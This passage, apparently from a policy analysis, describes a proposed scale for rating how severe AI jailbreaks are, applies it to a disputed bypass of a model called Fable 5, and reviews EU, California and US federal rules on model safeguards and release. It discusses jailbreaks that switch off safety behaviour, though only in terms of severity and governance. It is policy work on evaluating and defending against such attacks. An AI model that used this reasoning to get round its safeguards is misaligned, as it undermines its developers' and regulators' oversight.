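| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt |
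| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. The assessor can't lower that level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon.

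Amazon's bypass would score high for discoverability because its wording was so ordinary. The manual steps afterwards would lower its score for ease of weaponisation. But on Anthropic's evidence, other models could do everything in the report, so the capability gain was zero and the bypass is CJS-0. If the same request had uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 could find, an assessor would score capability gain higher. The other three axes would then affect the level, which could rise well above zero. Using the scale wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether other models could do the same work.

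Anthropic's published examples cover both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switched off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would be rated CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials would be rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

A jailbreak's severity level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it before then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so Anthropic gives the same jailbreak a capability gain of zero.

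Measuring uplift in this way is sensible, but it means the least careful provider can lower the scores of all the others. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can already get help from it, so they gain less capability from jailbreaking a better-protected model. An assessor could avoid this problem by also asking what an attacker could do if every provider fixed the same weakness.

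The scale also leaves out the side effects of a repair, such as the June classifier's extra false alarms. A provider needs to estimate those side effects as well as the severity of the jailbreak before it decides what to fix. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it gives no guidance on a jailbreak that helps with a pathogen.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it proposed the scale just after the government had punished it for a bypass that the scale would rate as harmless. Having Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to draft the framework reduces this concern, though helping to write a standard doesn't commit a company to using it. Anthropic has said it will use the scale to guide its own responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity.

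### What the law asks of safeguards

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply. RUSI notes that the Act also lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate models itself, with help from independent experts. These powers are public, so a company can see what an official may ask for. But the code tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, so a company could give them very little and still say it had followed the code.

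California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't specify how well a safeguard must work, so a developer whose framework promises little can comply with limited protection. A jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone is hurt would probably not count as a critical incident.

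President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary national scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies create a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. If the model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners" receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

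The test measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work, so two models with the same abilities would get the same result even if only one had safeguards. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation recommends that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Without published criteria, a company that doesn't get early access can't tell which requirements it didn't meet.

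### Licensing in practice

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, sets out the evidence. Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. Companies may call their cooperation voluntary, but they have seen that the government can force a company to withdraw its models if it refuses.

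The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Its argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, since OpenAI delayed a major release without a legal order. But calling the system licensing makes it sound more orderly than it is. A licensed company knows that it may sell its product and what could make it lose that right. Anthropic notified the government, heard no objection and still lost its models three days after launch.

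The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer therefore can't design its safeguards to meet the framework unless officials privately tell it what the framework requires.

Neither Conner nor Anthropic objects to the government having the power to stop a dangerous release. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic asks for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Under rules like those, the Commerce Department would have had to describe the bypass in its directive, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to compare Fable 5's answers with those of the weaker models.
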